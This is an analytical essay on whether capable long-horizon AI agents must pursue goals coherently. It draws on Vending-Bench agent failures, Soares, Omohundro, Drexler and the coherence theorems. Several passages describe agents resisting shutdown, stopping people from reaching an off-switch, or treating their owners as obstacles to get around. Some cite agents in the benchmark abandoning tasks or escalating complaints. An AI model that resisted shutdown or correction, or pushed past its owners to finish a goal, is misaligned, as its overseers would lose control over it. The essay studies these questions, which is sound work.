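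Small weaknesses in this ability can greatly reduce an agent's chance of finishing a long job. Suppose a job has 40 obstacles, each serious enough to end it, and the agent recovers from each with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others. It finishes the job with a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. At 99 percent per obstacle it finishes about 67 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent about 96 percent. So an agent that already handles nearly every obstacle well can seem incapable of year-long jobs, and a modest improvement can make it look like a different kind of system. Real runs are less tidy than this, but the calculation shows why someone might see the Vending-Bench collapses as a matter of degree.

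Yudkowsky and Soares develop the idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. *Resources for Chapter 3*, a page of the supplement, says an AI that wants things will steer the world toward certain outcomes, anticipate obstacles, adapt to changes and stay focused. Another page, *The Road to Wanting*, traces this behaviour from very simple systems upward. A thermostat holds a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67, it never turns the heater off. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to check for problems. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while she was inside, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported that he could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the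 same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds.

OpenAI's o3-mini behaved much like the stuck wasp when it kept announcing that it would move to the next day. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution kept producing animals that learn from failure because a general strategy works against more obstacles than a script does. They compare a driver who has memorized a list of turns with one who has learned the street map and can plan a route between any two points. They expect AI training to reinforce planning gradually, because even a little of it helps. They also warn against reading too much into the stuck wasp, which may have been a fairly flexible animal with a glitch in one situation. The same caution applies to a model that manages a shop well in one run and fails in the next.

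### A supplier fails on day 40

An invented example shows how much of this a long job needs. An agent has run a vending machine for 39 days. It sells 15 cans a day at $2 each and buys them for $0.80, which leaves $18 a day. On the morning of day 40, it has 120 cans left and expects a delivery it paid $200 for in advance. The delivery does not arrive because the supplier has gone out of business.

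The agent first has to notice that a delivery is missing, which requires a record of what was due to compare with what arrived. Most of the Vending-Bench collapses began at this point, when agents assumed that an order had arrived because its delivery date had come. The agent also has to find out whether the delivery is late or the supplier has gone out of business, perhaps by sending an email and waiting a day. Then it has to work out what the failure means for the business. At 15 cans a day, the machine will be empty by the morning of day 48. If other wholesalers take three days to deliver, the agent has until day 45 to find one and place an order. If the best replacement charges $1.10 a can, the profit falls to $13.50 a day, which is still far better than an empty machine.

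After that the agent has to go back to selling drinks. The missing $200 is worth an email or two. But if the agent neglected everything else to pursue the refund, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its daily demands, it would lose $13.50 for every day the machine stood empty, and after 15 days it would have lost more than the refund. The agent has to treat both the supplier and the refund as means to a profit, and drop either one when it stops helping.

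This requires the agent to still be trying to make money from the machine on day 41, when its usual way of doing so has stopped working. It doesn't require a utility function, an interest in the agent's own survival, or a wish to run another shop afterwards.

### What a checklist could supply

The scaffold could do some of this work by showing the model a short list every morning: compare deliveries due with deliveries received, email any late supplier, order two weeks' stock elsewhere if nobody answers within a day, and reread the objective before doing anything else. With that list, a model that remembered nothing from the day before could probably get through day 40. Much of the persistence would then be in a text file that the owner can read and edit.

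Whether a list like this is enough depends on how easily someone else could take over the job. A LessWrong commenter suggests imagining that a company fires the worker halfway through and brings in a capable stranger. If the stranger can carry on after a brief look at the notes, a series of short-lived agents may be able to do the job too. Running a vending machine easily passes this test. The engineering projects Soares had in mind probably fail it, because much of the progress on them is understanding that builds up in someone's head. The strong results on Vending-Bench 2 are therefore weaker evidence for his thesis than they seem.

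Defenders of the thesis can reply that a checklist covers only what its writer foresaw. The new supplier might send cans too wide for the machine, or the bank might freeze the account. The programmer can add a line after each mishap, but the agent will still be following a fixed script, like the wasp. Or the programmer can tell the agent to find another way whenever something blocks the objective. That instruction covers every case, but only a model that can already recover from surprises can follow it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, did not go back to work after closing its shop, despite automatic reminders.

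A good scaffold does not strictly count against Soares, either. His definition concerns only what an observer sees, so if the model and its checklist together keep selling drinks through every mishap, the combined system counts as wanting to sell drinks. Still, whether the persistence comes from the model or the checklist matters for safety, because an owner can delete a line from a checklist without meeting resistance.

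Eric Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) takes the idea of outside support much further. In his scheme, some AI models draft alternative plans, others help people evaluate them, and decision-makers choose one or ask for changes. Other models then carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources, while still others track the results so that people can revise the plan. Large human organizations already work roughly like this. Drexler thinks this arrangement could manage projects of any size without a single powerful agent pursuing its own goals, though he says it would not address some kinds of failure.

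Checking can also make up for an agent's unreliability by selecting its successful attempts. The agent that finishes 13 percent of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 75 percent of the time. If the job is to write a program and someone can test the results, running the agent repeatedly and keeping a program that works is fairly reliable. This method doesn't work for running a real shop, because the owner can't repeat the same year and keep the best result.

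### What the industry is buying

The main reason for thinking that the gap is temporary is that customers would rather do without outside support, which costs money and takes people's time. One reader of Hägele and colleagues' paper asked how anyone could think that agents become less coherent as they improve, when the industry is so eager for them to stay on track for longer. Another wrote that if companies want a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", the geniuses will need to be good at pursuing long, complicated goals together.

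A more careful commenter granted that a system can be capable without being coherent. A developer could make a system better at almost everything except breaking a new problem down into problems it can already solve. It might then outperform most people at most tasks and still make no progress on anything really new. But the commenter thought this hardly mattered, since companies are explicitly trying to build intelligence that stays coherent over a long task.

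In a 2024 review of Soares's post, Steven Byrnes described how people who worry about AI risk are relieved that language models do not try hard to accomplish long-term goals on their own. People who want an AI that can found and run companies see this as a problem and set about fixing it. Any progress they make takes away the first group's reason for relief.

Training can apply this pressure without anyone measuring coherence. If a developer scores a model on a shop's profit after a simulated year, runs in which it finds a new supplier will score well, while runs in which it closes the business and writes to the FBI will score badly, and training will make that behaviour rarer. But a single score after thousands of steps gives little indication of which step went wrong, so learning from it may be slow. The score also doesn't penalise inconsistencies that leave profit unchanged, such as a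 circular preference among three brands of crisps that no supplier exploits. Training pressure, like competition for customers, therefore supports the modest version of the premise more than the demanding one.

People who make this argument often point to the rapid growth of AI agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which researchers predict the agent will succeed half the time. But METR (2026), which developed the measure, warns that it is not the length of time an AI can work independently. A model might stay on task indefinitely and still have a time horizon of ten minutes, because anything that takes a person longer is too difficult for it. A rising time horizon may therefore reflect better persistence, greater skill or both.

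### Goals that outlast the task

Suppose the pressure does produce agents that pursue an assigned objective until the job is over. The usual argument about risk often also assumes that the agent carries a goal from one job to the next.

Suppose an agent's only goal is the vending machine's profit up to day 365. A shutdown on day 200 would forfeit 165 days of profit, so the agent has the same kind of reason to prevent it as to replace a failed supplier. By day 366 it has nothing left to lose and no such reason to resist. An agent whose goal is vending profits in general, this year and every year after, has reason to resist on both days. If its owner moves it to the payroll department, it also has reason to steer the company's money toward vending machines. The two agents might behave identically during the first year, so even perfect goal persistence within a run would not show an observer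 which goal the agent has.

Omohundro's chess robot resists the engineer because its utility function counts all the games it will ever win. An ordinary chess program pursues checkmate just as relentlessly but does nothing to secure another game. Drexler argues that training a system to win a game does not teach it to want to play often, or at all. He also thinks evolution is a misleading guide. Animals that failed to keep themselves alive left no descendants, so lasting drives such as self-preservation became basic to every animal. Machine learning selects parameters for task performance, not for the system's own survival.

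Soares replies that training may not instil the goal it rewards. He argues that an AI must pursue some target robustly to do well on long tasks, but the target need not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting things that used to help with that, such as good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. They later invented birth control, even though it works against passing on their genes. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, in the book's supplement, argues that a drive can help with a task without exactly matching the task's goal. A model trained on thousands of different tasks might similarly acquire a drive towards something they had in common, perhaps having spare money, and keep that drive in later tasks.

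That is possible, but success at long tasks does not imply it. Soares says he supports this claim with even less argument than his main one. Settling the question requires evidence about what capable models pursue when their assignments change or conflict with something else. Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning, imitation of people in the training text and economic pressure could all lead to self-preserving behaviour, but he treats these as consequences of design choices that developers could make differently.

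The distinction also matters less as jobs get longer. An agent with a ten-year project has a reason to resist interference for ten years, and it could do great harm in that time without caring about what happens afterwards. This concern is serious for long, open-ended assignments, but much weaker for an agent that gets a new objective every day.

### Suppliers, owners and other obstacles

Soares writes that once developers have built something that excels at getting around whatever blocks its plans, their attempt to shut it down is just another obstacle. His definition of wanting does not establish this. He says himself that wanting comes in degrees, and a system may overcome many obstacles of one kind and none of another. For example, an agent could replace any number of failed suppliers and still close the shop when the owner tells it to.

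Byrnes lists this among the ways an AI could pursue long-term goals without disaster. The AI might want both to finish the job and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Developers might also design its desires so that they do not generalize to unfamiliar situations in ways that make betrayal look attractive. Or they might keep people in the loop and not build autonomous long-term agents at all, despite the economic pressure to build them. He considers all of these possible in principle but expects plenty of difficulties.

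Soares calls his thesis almost tautological, which makes it hard to deny but limits what it can prove. If wanting only means reaching an outcome despite obstacles, then agents that finish hard tasks do want things, but nothing follows about whether they would resist being switched off. A broader definition that includes getting around the people in charge would make the thesis directly relevant to risk, but it would then need evidence that such behaviour comes with success at long tasks.

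His best answer concerns the hardest problems, which an AI could solve only by becoming smarter and developing tools that do not exist yet. Nobody can list in advance the obstacles it may remove along the way, so it needs a general skill at removing them, and by default that skill applies to its owners too. This is a good reason to worry about very capable agents, but it does not settle whether developers could train an AI to make an exception for its owners.

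### Telling a gap from a permanent feature

Anyone can explain away any failure by saying that the agent was not capable enough yet, so the view needs a claim that could turn out to be false. Soares claims that success at long, surprising tasks and persistence toward a single end should rise together in the same systems.

People who think the premise is simply wrong have no reason to expect this, and on the hot mess theory persistence should if anything get worse. People who think language-model agents were never the kind of system the premise describes can accept that agents will finish longer jobs, but they may expect this persistence to keep depending on the instructions, reminders and checks around the model. If incoherence is a gap in capability, better models should need those supports less. An experimenter could test this by giving a weaker and a stronger model the same job, first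 with a checklist and reminders and then without them, and adding an obstacle that neither the instructions nor the training covered. If the capability-gap view is right, removing the supports should hurt the stronger model much less.

The view would lose support if companies trained hard on long tasks for several years, and models kept improving at short, difficult problems but recovered from unexpected obstacles no more often than before. It would also lose support if agents came to finish large, novel projects only because their scaffolds had improved, while the models themselves still drifted from the objective unless reminded of it. The result could also be mixed, with agents becoming excellent at replacing suppliers but no more inclined to get around their owners. Soares would then be right that long tasks require wanting, but wrong to expect a capable agent to treat its owner as one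 more obstacle.

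## The view that current agents fall outside the premise's scope

A defender of the premise can also decline to predict anything about the next model and argue instead that the premise may never have concerned agents like the ones in Vending-Bench. If it didn't, those agents' collapses are not evidence for or against it.

People exclude current agents from the premise's scope for two largely unrelated reasons. The first is that the agents are too weak, because the premise concerns systems so capable that people could not spot their mistakes. The second is that a language model is the wrong kind of system, however capable it becomes, because it imitates characters or follows written instructions instead of pursuing its own goal.

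### Agents whose mistakes nobody can predict

Yudkowsky states the condition behind the degree version most sharply in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. He calls an agent efficient, relative to a person and within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the person can systematically predict. This applies to both the agent's estimates and its strategies. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10 percent too high, because the agent could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate itself. Its strategies must do at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the person can think of. If someone predicts that a paperclip maximizer will follow a plan that yields a thousand paperclips, and a listener thinks of one that yields two thousand, the prediction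 is wrong unless the second plan has a hidden flaw or the first is better than it looks.

Chess programs come closest to being efficient agents. An amateur who sees a strong program make a strange move should conclude that the move is better than it seems. In Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, Yudkowsky says that unaided people could no longer detect any systematic preference in the chess engines of 2015 for moves other than winning ones. He knew of no agent with efficient strategies outside such narrow domains. He excluded corporations because a company's share price often rises when the company finally corrects a mistake that many investors had recognized for years.

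The Vending-Bench agents fall far short of this standard. One reported a $2 fee to the FBI, and almost any reader of the transcripts could think of a better response.

If the premise applies only to efficient agents, however, it has almost no content. Paying for circular taxi rides is a predictable error, so an agent that makes no errors people can predict cannot, by definition, show predictable incoherence that leaves it worse off. The substantive claim is that sufficient capability produces efficiency. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the article's comments that few arguments about superintelligence rely on efficiency. He said they usually concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways, and he saw no qualitative change in the safety problem when a system becomes smarter in every way. The reply called efficiency extremely plausible given enough cognitive power,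 but conceded that people often assume it when their conclusion needs much less.

### The bird and the bumper

Omohundro's condition is self-improvement. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, Omohundro (2007) described a bird that mistook its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for a rival. It flew at the reflection for hours, then came back every day for a month. He explained that evolution had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had never encountered bumpers.

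A language-model agent resembles the bird in this respect. Its network normally stays fixed during a run, and its training covered only some of the situations it may face, so a delivery that arrives a few hours later than expected can set off a loop. Omohundro told the story to show what a system may do when it cannot repair itself, and he clearly did not think it counted against his prediction about systems that can.

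Bostrom requires a "sufficient level of intelligence" and says he mainly has in mind a superintelligent agent whose instrumental reasoning far exceeds any human's. He gives no cut-off, but writes that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognize its instrumental reasons. If so, a weak agent's failure to protect its goal is unsurprising, but somewhat more capable agents should already recognize such reasons somewhat more often. His account fits the capability-gap view at least as well as it fits a strict exclusion.

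Bostrom also mentions in passing that motivations may need to be functionally integrated with an agent's decision-making processes for the agent to have them at all. A defender of the kind version doubts that a sentence in a prompt is integrated in that way.

### Characters and written instructions

In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the pseudonymous writer Janus published the essay *Simulators*. According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, writers in the 2010s debated which of several AI designs was safest, and Janus argued that language models such as GPT fit none of them. A network trained only to predict text is not rewarded when one of its characters succeeds. It can write a smuggler's plan and then, just as readily, the customs officer's plan to stop him.

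Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed this idea for chatbots. A hidden prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such a character plausibly would. The growing conversation adds to that description or overwrites it, so the character can change. Shanahan et al. compare the model to an improv actor, who has not studied a part beforehand.

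Their clearest illustration is the game of twenty questions. When asked to think of an object, the model does not choose one. It makes each answer consistent with its earlier answers, and at the end it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. The exception is a model that records its choice, for example in hidden notes.

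An agent told to run a vending machine may not have firmly adopted the goal of making a profit, just as the model had not firmly chosen an object. It is continuing a record in which a shopkeeper has so far tried to make money. Once the record fills with errors and unanswered complaints, it can plausibly continue with the shopkeeper feeling wronged or despairing. Claude 3.5 Haiku's escalating demands and Gemini 2.0 Flash's story about a despondent vending agent both fit this description. But role play explains the later messages better than the first mistake, which was usually an ordinary misreading of a delivery date.

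AI Impacts gives a reason for excluding current agents that does not depend on a theory of language models. An agent with inconsistent preferences will not necessarily repair them. To do so, it must detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to make fixing it a priority, treat that loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. A language-model agent usually fails the last condition during a run, because it can write itself a note but cannot retrain its own network. AI Impacts adds that an outsider with power over the agent, such as its developer, might correct the preferences instead.

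Some defenders of the kind version put more weight on where the objective is stored. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to copy its utility function and lock the copies in safe places. A language-model agent's assignment is a few sentences that its owner can read and replace, and the agent will normally start on the new job without protest. This distinguishes the agent from the chess robot, but it does not show that the assignment alone guides the agent. The network determines how the agent interprets those sentences and what else influences it, and developers shape the network through training.

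### What reinforcement learning changes

Shanahan et al. limited their discussion to the base model, meaning the network before any reinforcement learning. None of the models in Vending-Bench was a base model, so the argument did not strictly cover them even in 2025. Developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning on long tasks.

An invented example shows what this can do to a cast of characters. Suppose that after a missed delivery a model continues as a patient shopkeeper in 60 percent of runs and as a wronged one in 40 percent. The patient shopkeeper ends the year in profit nine times out of ten, and the wronged one only once. The developer keeps the profitable runs and trains the model to imitate them. Patient shopkeepers account for 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of all the runs, and wronged ones for 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the patient character now appears in

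0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) ≈ 93 percent

of the examples. If the model learns these proportions exactly, a second round brings the figure to about 99 percent.

Describing the model as role-playing no longer gives a reason to expect drift, because training has selected the character that keeps going. The description could still apply to everything the model does, since the model still continues text. The developer did not have to build a unitary optimizer to get this result. Reinforcement learning therefore undermines the kind version as an explanation of why agents drift, but it leaves open whether there is a goal underneath the character. Other characters may also return in situations the training never covered.

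The claim that current agents differ in kind from coherent optimizers offers little reassurance about safety. Shanahan and colleagues point out that stories about a rogue AI attacking people to protect itself are common in the training text, so a suitably prompted model will play that part. They also concede that once a model can send emails, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot".

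### No forecast about the next model

On both the capability-gap view and the degree version, the agents of 2025 were too weak, but the predictions differ. If agents became more skilled but no steadier, that would count against Soares's thesis, though not against the degree version as long as the agents remained below the threshold. The degree version allows coherence to rise steadily, stay flat until some late point, or even fall first.

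Yudkowsky seems to expect a more gradual change. In Arbital's article on sufficiently optimized agents, he describes agents going from less advanced and incoherent to advanced and coherent as they undergo more optimization. A defender of the degree version may accept this but doesn't have to. A defender of the kind version is even less committed to it, since a company might make its agents steadier with better prompts, notes and training without ever producing the sort of system Omohundro described.

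### What the exclusion costs

This freedom has a price, which a short calculation with invented numbers makes clear. Someone is 60 percent confident in the premise, so the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5. They then learn that today's agents often drift. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

1.5 × (probability of drift if the premise is true) / (probability of drift if it is false).

If today's agents are entirely outside the premise's scope, its truth makes no difference to how they behave, so neither drift nor steadiness in them should change anyone's confidence in it. For example, the probability of drift might be 0.8 whether the premise is true or false. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, and someone who was 60 percent confident in the premise remains so after seeing drift. The same holds for steadiness, which would have a probability of 0.2 in either case.

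A second person thinks there is a one in four chance that today's agents are within the premise's scope, and that if the premise is true, agents within its scope don't drift. The probability of drift if the premise is true is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6. Seeing drift multiplies the odds that the premise is true by 0.6/0.8, which brings them to 1.125, or about 53 percent. Seeing steady behaviour multiplies them by 0.4/0.2, which brings them to 3, or 75 percent.

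| Chance that today's agents are in scope | Confidence at first | After seeing drift | After seeing steady behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| One in four | 60% | 53% | 75% |

So anyone who dismissed the collapses of 2025 as irrelevant to the premise cannot cite the steady results on Vending-Bench 2 as support for it.

Excluding current agents also limits what the premise can predict. If a language-model agent does not pursue a stable goal, the premise gives no reason to expect it to resist shutdown to protect one. It may resist for some other reason, such as imitating a story, but that requires a separate argument. People who worry about future agents would also have to explain how those agents will come within the premise's scope.

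### Whether the scope was there from the start

The original texts largely contradict the suspicion critics may have that defenders limited the premise to more capable systems only after real agents failed to fit it. Omohundro already limited the claim to "sufficiently advanced AI systems" in the abstract of his paper on basic drives. Bostrom included his condition about intelligence in the statement of his thesis, and Yudkowsky excluded corporations, which are powerful and visibly fallible, before anyone had built a language-model agent.

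But these writers left the limits vague, and Omohundro sometimes ignored them. In the 2007 talk he began with self-improving systems and then said that the discussion "actually applies to all AIs", because any rational system would want to improve itself. He later wrote on his website, Self-Aware Systems, that the drives apply to any system trying to accomplish something. These statements encouraged the mistaken reading that he meant existing software. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 critique from Responsible Intelligent Systems, summarized Omohundro's paper as a claim about AIs "of the kind we already have", overlooking the condition in the paper's abstract.

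The version based on the kind of system has much weaker support in these texts. Omohundro's abstract covers advanced systems "of any design", and his talk named neural networks among the possible starting points. Benson-Tilsen and Soares repeated the phrase when they summarized his argument in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, so other researchers understood the claim just as broadly. Yudkowsky was more careful. He thought it highly probable that at least some highly optimized designs would escape his argument, and he gave a 75 percent chance that an AI powerful enough to matter would have been through strong, general optimization. He did not say that text predictors would be an exception.

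Excluding language models because of the kind of system they are is therefore a concession. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, separates the weak claim that an ordinary AI design could end up with the drives he describes from the strong claim that it very likely would. It finds good evidence in the paper for the weak claim but says the strong one needs further assumptions. If the design behind most of today's agents never develops such drives, however capable it becomes, the weak claim may still hold, but the strong one is seriously doubtful.

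### A threshold that someone could observe

A usable threshold for calling an agent advanced must be defined without reference to coherence. If an agent counts as advanced only once it stops making foolish mistakes, no foolish mistake can count against the premise. Efficiency has this defect as a threshold, although it is easy enough to test. Before each run, researchers can ask people to predict the agent's errors or propose a better plan, then check whether they succeed more often than chance.

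Yudkowsky offers a better candidate for the threshold in Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*. He says that "advanced" has no neat definition, but he specifies when an AI might start to resist being switched off. It would need to know that it is a computer program with an off-switch and that its goals are less likely to be achieved if it is switched off. It would also need to reason backward from goals to actions across many domains. Bees and beavers can't do this, since neither can study the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. Efficiency relative to humanity is sufficient for several of the dangerous abilities on his list, but he says it is not necessary. Christiano complained in the comments that Yudkowsky switched between extremely powerful agents and ones that are better than people at only some tasks. The off-switch threshold could apply to the second group.

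Today's leading models can explain that they run on computers that people can turn off, and agents built on them combine programming, correspondence and accounting in one job. It is less clear whether they use such knowledge to choose their actions. An experimenter could test this by giving a vending agent a problem that it can solve only by linking facts that no instruction connects. For example, sales might collapse every third week because the offices upstairs are empty, which the agent could learn only from a notice about parking. By this standard, the best current agents are close enough to the threshold that it is hard to justify confidently excluding them from the premise's scope, and the second row of the table describes the evidence better than the first.

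Omohundro's condition suggests a harder test. After a failed run, the experimenter could give the agent the transcript and let it rewrite its own notes, tools and reminders. A weak agent would repeat the error. A stronger one would fix it, and the kind of system Omohundro meant would also fix weaknesses that had not yet caused a failure. If an agent passed both tests and still abandoned its shop over a late delivery, it would be a counterexample even to the modest version of the premise.

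## What the coherence theorems predict about observable behaviour

An agent that passed both tests and still abandoned its shop would be evidence against the premise, but it would not contradict any coherence theorem. The theorems apply to agents whose preferences already meet certain conditions, and they don't specify what those preferences are about. If the theorems predict nothing about what an agent will do, its success or failure can't be evidence for or against them.

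### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Write X ≽ Y when an agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y when it strictly prefers X. X, Y and Z may be certain outcomes or gambles, and pX + (1 − p)Z is the gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. In this notation, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions are:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
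- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 give pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

By their theorem, the agents that meet all four are exactly the expected-utility maximizers.

Suppose an agent's month can end with $0, $500 or $1,000, and it prefers more money to less. Set the utility of $0 at 0 and that of $1,000 at 1, which only fixes the scale. An experimenter finds that the agent is indifferent between a certain $500 and a 60 percent chance of $1,000, so the utility of $500 is 0.6. The experimenter can now predict choices the agent has never faced. An even chance of $500 or $1,000 is worth

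0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8,

while a 75 percent chance of $1,000 is worth 0.75, so the agent should take the even chance. If it doesn't, its preferences break at least one of the conditions. The theorem itself survives, because it covers only agents that meet them all.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes the theorem as a compact way to write down an agent's choices. There are infinitely many gambles over three outcomes, but three numbers, one for each outcome, determine every choice between those gambles. The theorem doesn't restrict what the numbers are or what counts as an outcome.

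### Thirty emails to one supplier

In 2018 Shah used that freedom to show that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A history is everything that happens during a run, including all the agent's actions. If a utility function assigns 1 to the exact history the agent produces and 0 to all others, the agent gets the highest possible utility, whatever it did.

A hypothetical agent starts a month with $500 and an empty vending machine that costs it $2 a day. Its supplier has gone out of business, but the agent sends the supplier the same email every morning for 30 days and ends the month with $440. If it had written to another wholesaler on the first day, it would have ended with $700. Even if its only choice each morning were whether to send the email, there would be 2³⁰ possible histories, or about a billion. Shah's function gives 1 to the history with thirty emails and 0 to every other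 history, including one in which the agent gives up on day 12 and orders crisps.

If utility depends only on the final bank balance, doing nothing all month must have the same utility as sending the thirty emails, because both leave $440. This rules out Shah's function, which gave one of these histories 1 and the other 0. If the agent also prefers more money to less, $700 has a higher utility than $440, and sending thirty emails was a mistake.

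That verdict assumes that the agent preferred more money and knew the supplier had closed, and no theorem supplies either assumption. Without a preference for more money, the agent could have wanted to finish with exactly $440. If it expected a reply every morning, its forecasts were bad, but an agent can still maximize expected utility relative to bad forecasts. Most of the Vending-Bench collapses began with a false belief about a delivery, so they are poor evidence of inconsistent preferences even if only money counts.

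Judging an agent by its bank balance also leaves out things it might reasonably care about. An agent that refuses to lie to a supplier may end the month with $650 instead of $700. It looks irrational if we consider only the balance, but it may have a consistent preference for honest dealing. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This is not a money pump, because the traveller wanted to be in Paris for a while. Similarly, the taxi passenger who went round the Bay for $150 would not be irrational if they had wanted a tour.

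Defining outcomes as whole histories is too permissive, because any behaviour then counts as coherent, and defining them as the final state of the world is often too strict. An evaluator has to decide what the agent may care about before judging its behaviour incoherent, and that decision is partly a guess about the agent.

Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, and he did not conclude that advanced AI will be harmless. In the discussion of Grace's essay, he said he was objecting to an argument he used to hear fairly often, which went from intelligence to rationality, then to expected-utility maximization, and then to an AI that seizes resources and kills everyone. Under his construction, a robot that twitches at random also maximizes a utility function, but it does not seek resources. To work, the argument must include a further reason to think that the AI cares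 about things in the world.

### An agent that no utility function describes

Shah objects that any behaviour can be described as maximizing expected utility for some utility function. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can fail to maximize expected utility without being worse off for it.

Thornley disputes the claim that any agent that cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley reviewed the results that people cite for this claim and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the four conditions to a utility function and has nothing to do with dominated strategies. The same is true of the later theorems of Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey. Dutch book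 arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some suitable assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is easy to doubt. Suppose a company tells an agent to place a vending machine where it will make money and be useful to the public, without saying how to weigh the two. The agent can put the machine in a station, which is more profitable, or in a hospital, where people need it more, and it prefers neither. It might be indifferent, in which case a small improvement to either option would make it prefer that option. But if the station's rent falls by $50 a month and the agent still has no preference,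 it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

Now suppose the machine is in the station, and someone offers the agent a swap to the hospital, followed by a swap back to the same spot in the station at $50 a month more. The agent has no preference between the hospital and the station at either price, so it could accept both trades. It would then be paying $50 a month more for the same spot.

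No utility function fits these preferences. The hospital would need the same number as the cheap station and the same number as the expensive one, but the cheap station must have a higher number than the expensive one. (Shah's trick can still rationalize whatever the agent ends up doing, since it works on anything. It cannot turn the gap into a ranking of the three options.)

The agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It turned down the cheap station when it switched to the hospital. The expensive station is worse than the cheap one, so the agent refuses the second trade and stays with the hospital. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred the expensive station to the hospital. The agent is no easier to exploit here than an expected-utility maximizer.

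Thornley's proof that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backward from the later ones. The agent needs foresight because, if the hospital unexpectedly threw the machine out and the only places left were the expensive station and somewhere worse still, the rule would forbid both.

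Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends the result. Petersen's agent looks ahead at whole plans. It may follow any plan it now finds acceptable, unless that plan was clearly worse at an earlier point than another plan it now finds acceptable. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. Its preferences don't have to be fully transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference.

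### Whether the gap shows in behaviour

After the agent moved to the hospital, an observer would see it refuse the expensive station every time, as if it had an ordinary preference for the hospital. If every choice rules out some others in this way, an agent with incomplete preferences might gradually come to behave just like one with complete preferences.

Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it is limited. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off toward the hay, and its destination is then predictable. But it could equally well have gone to the water, so its choice does not reveal a preference for hay. Petersen finds no trammelling when the agent knows all its future choices in advance. Unexpected new options can cause some trammelling, but only up to a limit. Suppose the options fall into three groups, and the agent can compare any two options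 within a group but none across groups. If chance plays no part and the agent's comparisons are transitive, there will always be at least three options among which its choice stays arbitrary, however many unexpected options appear.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that this solves the problem only by definition. The agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, so all the trammelling happens at once, when it picks the plan. Thornley hoped to use preferential gaps to build agents that let people shut them down, but the commenter doubted that the gaps would help. An agent might have no preference between plans in which someone presses its off-switch and plans in which nobody does. If it picked a plan of the second kind, it might actively stop people from reaching the switch.

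Within one run, the agent with a gap in its preferences may be indistinguishable from a maximizer. Across runs, however, it should choose the station in some and the hospital in others, and continue to do so when the station's rent falls by $50. An agent that ends up in different places across runs may therefore have made a mistake in some of them, or it may have had no preference between the places.

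One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* rejected Thornley's argument more bluntly, objecting that the theorems plainly exist and are about coherence. The commenter also asked for a concrete case in which a powerful, economically useful system has incomplete preferences without being foolish. The complaint about the title is fair, since the dispute is partly about what counts as a "coherence theorem". The request for a useful example is harder to meet. One candidate is a machine-placing agent with two aims and no exchange rate between them, but its owner might well become frustrated and specify one.

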